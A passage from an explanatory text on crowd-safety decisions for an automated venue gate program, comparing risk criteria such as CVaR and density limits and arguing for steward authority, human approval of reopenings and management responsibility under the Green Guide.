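| Weighted penalty | Price of a death | The price is below 44 million person-minutes |
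| CVaR, worst 5% | Price of a death and size of the tail | The price is below 2.2 million person-minutes |
| Limit on expected deaths | Deaths per event | The limit is 0.005 or higher |
| Limit on the chance of a crush | Probability per event | The limit is 1 in 10,000 or higher |
| Hard limit | People per square metre | The crowd never exceeds the limit |

A density limit is easier to scrutinise than a tail percentage. Stewards, police and visitors can look at a crowd of 3 people per square metre and argue about whether that is too many, but hardly anyone can say whether a tail of 5% is better than one of 1%. Setting the limit is still a moral choice, since a lower one means longer waits and fewer visitors.

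SGSA wants a competent person with training and experience to assess capacity. Its *Guide to Safety at Sports Grounds (Green Guide)* states that a ground's management is responsible at all times for everyone in it. By that principle, managers who buy a gate program can't leave the number to its supplier. They should approve the number in writing before the event, when no crowd is waiting to get in.

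Managers also have to decide whether the program advises staff or acts by itself. If it advises, a person can catch its errors, but this takes time. If staff need two minutes to check the picture and decide, T in the gate rule rises from 60 to 180 seconds, and the safe threshold for the hall falls from 900 people to 1,200 − 5 × 180 = 300. A venue that insists on human approval for every closure would have to stop entry with the hall three-quarters empty, or let people in more slowly all evening.

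Automatic closing is easier to justify than automatic opening. A needless closure usually delays people, whereas an opening can send them somewhere already full, as opening Gate C did at Hillsborough. It is reasonable to let the program close the entrance at the threshold and tell staff at once, but to have a person check the space beyond before approving any reopening.

People also need the authority to stop entry when the program would allow it. A steward may notice a fallen child or a locked exit long before the count reaches 900. The program should not be able to override a steward's stop, even though the stop may prove needless. At 8 arrivals a second, a two-minute stop leaves 960 people outside, who need 320 square metres to keep their density at 3 people per square metre.
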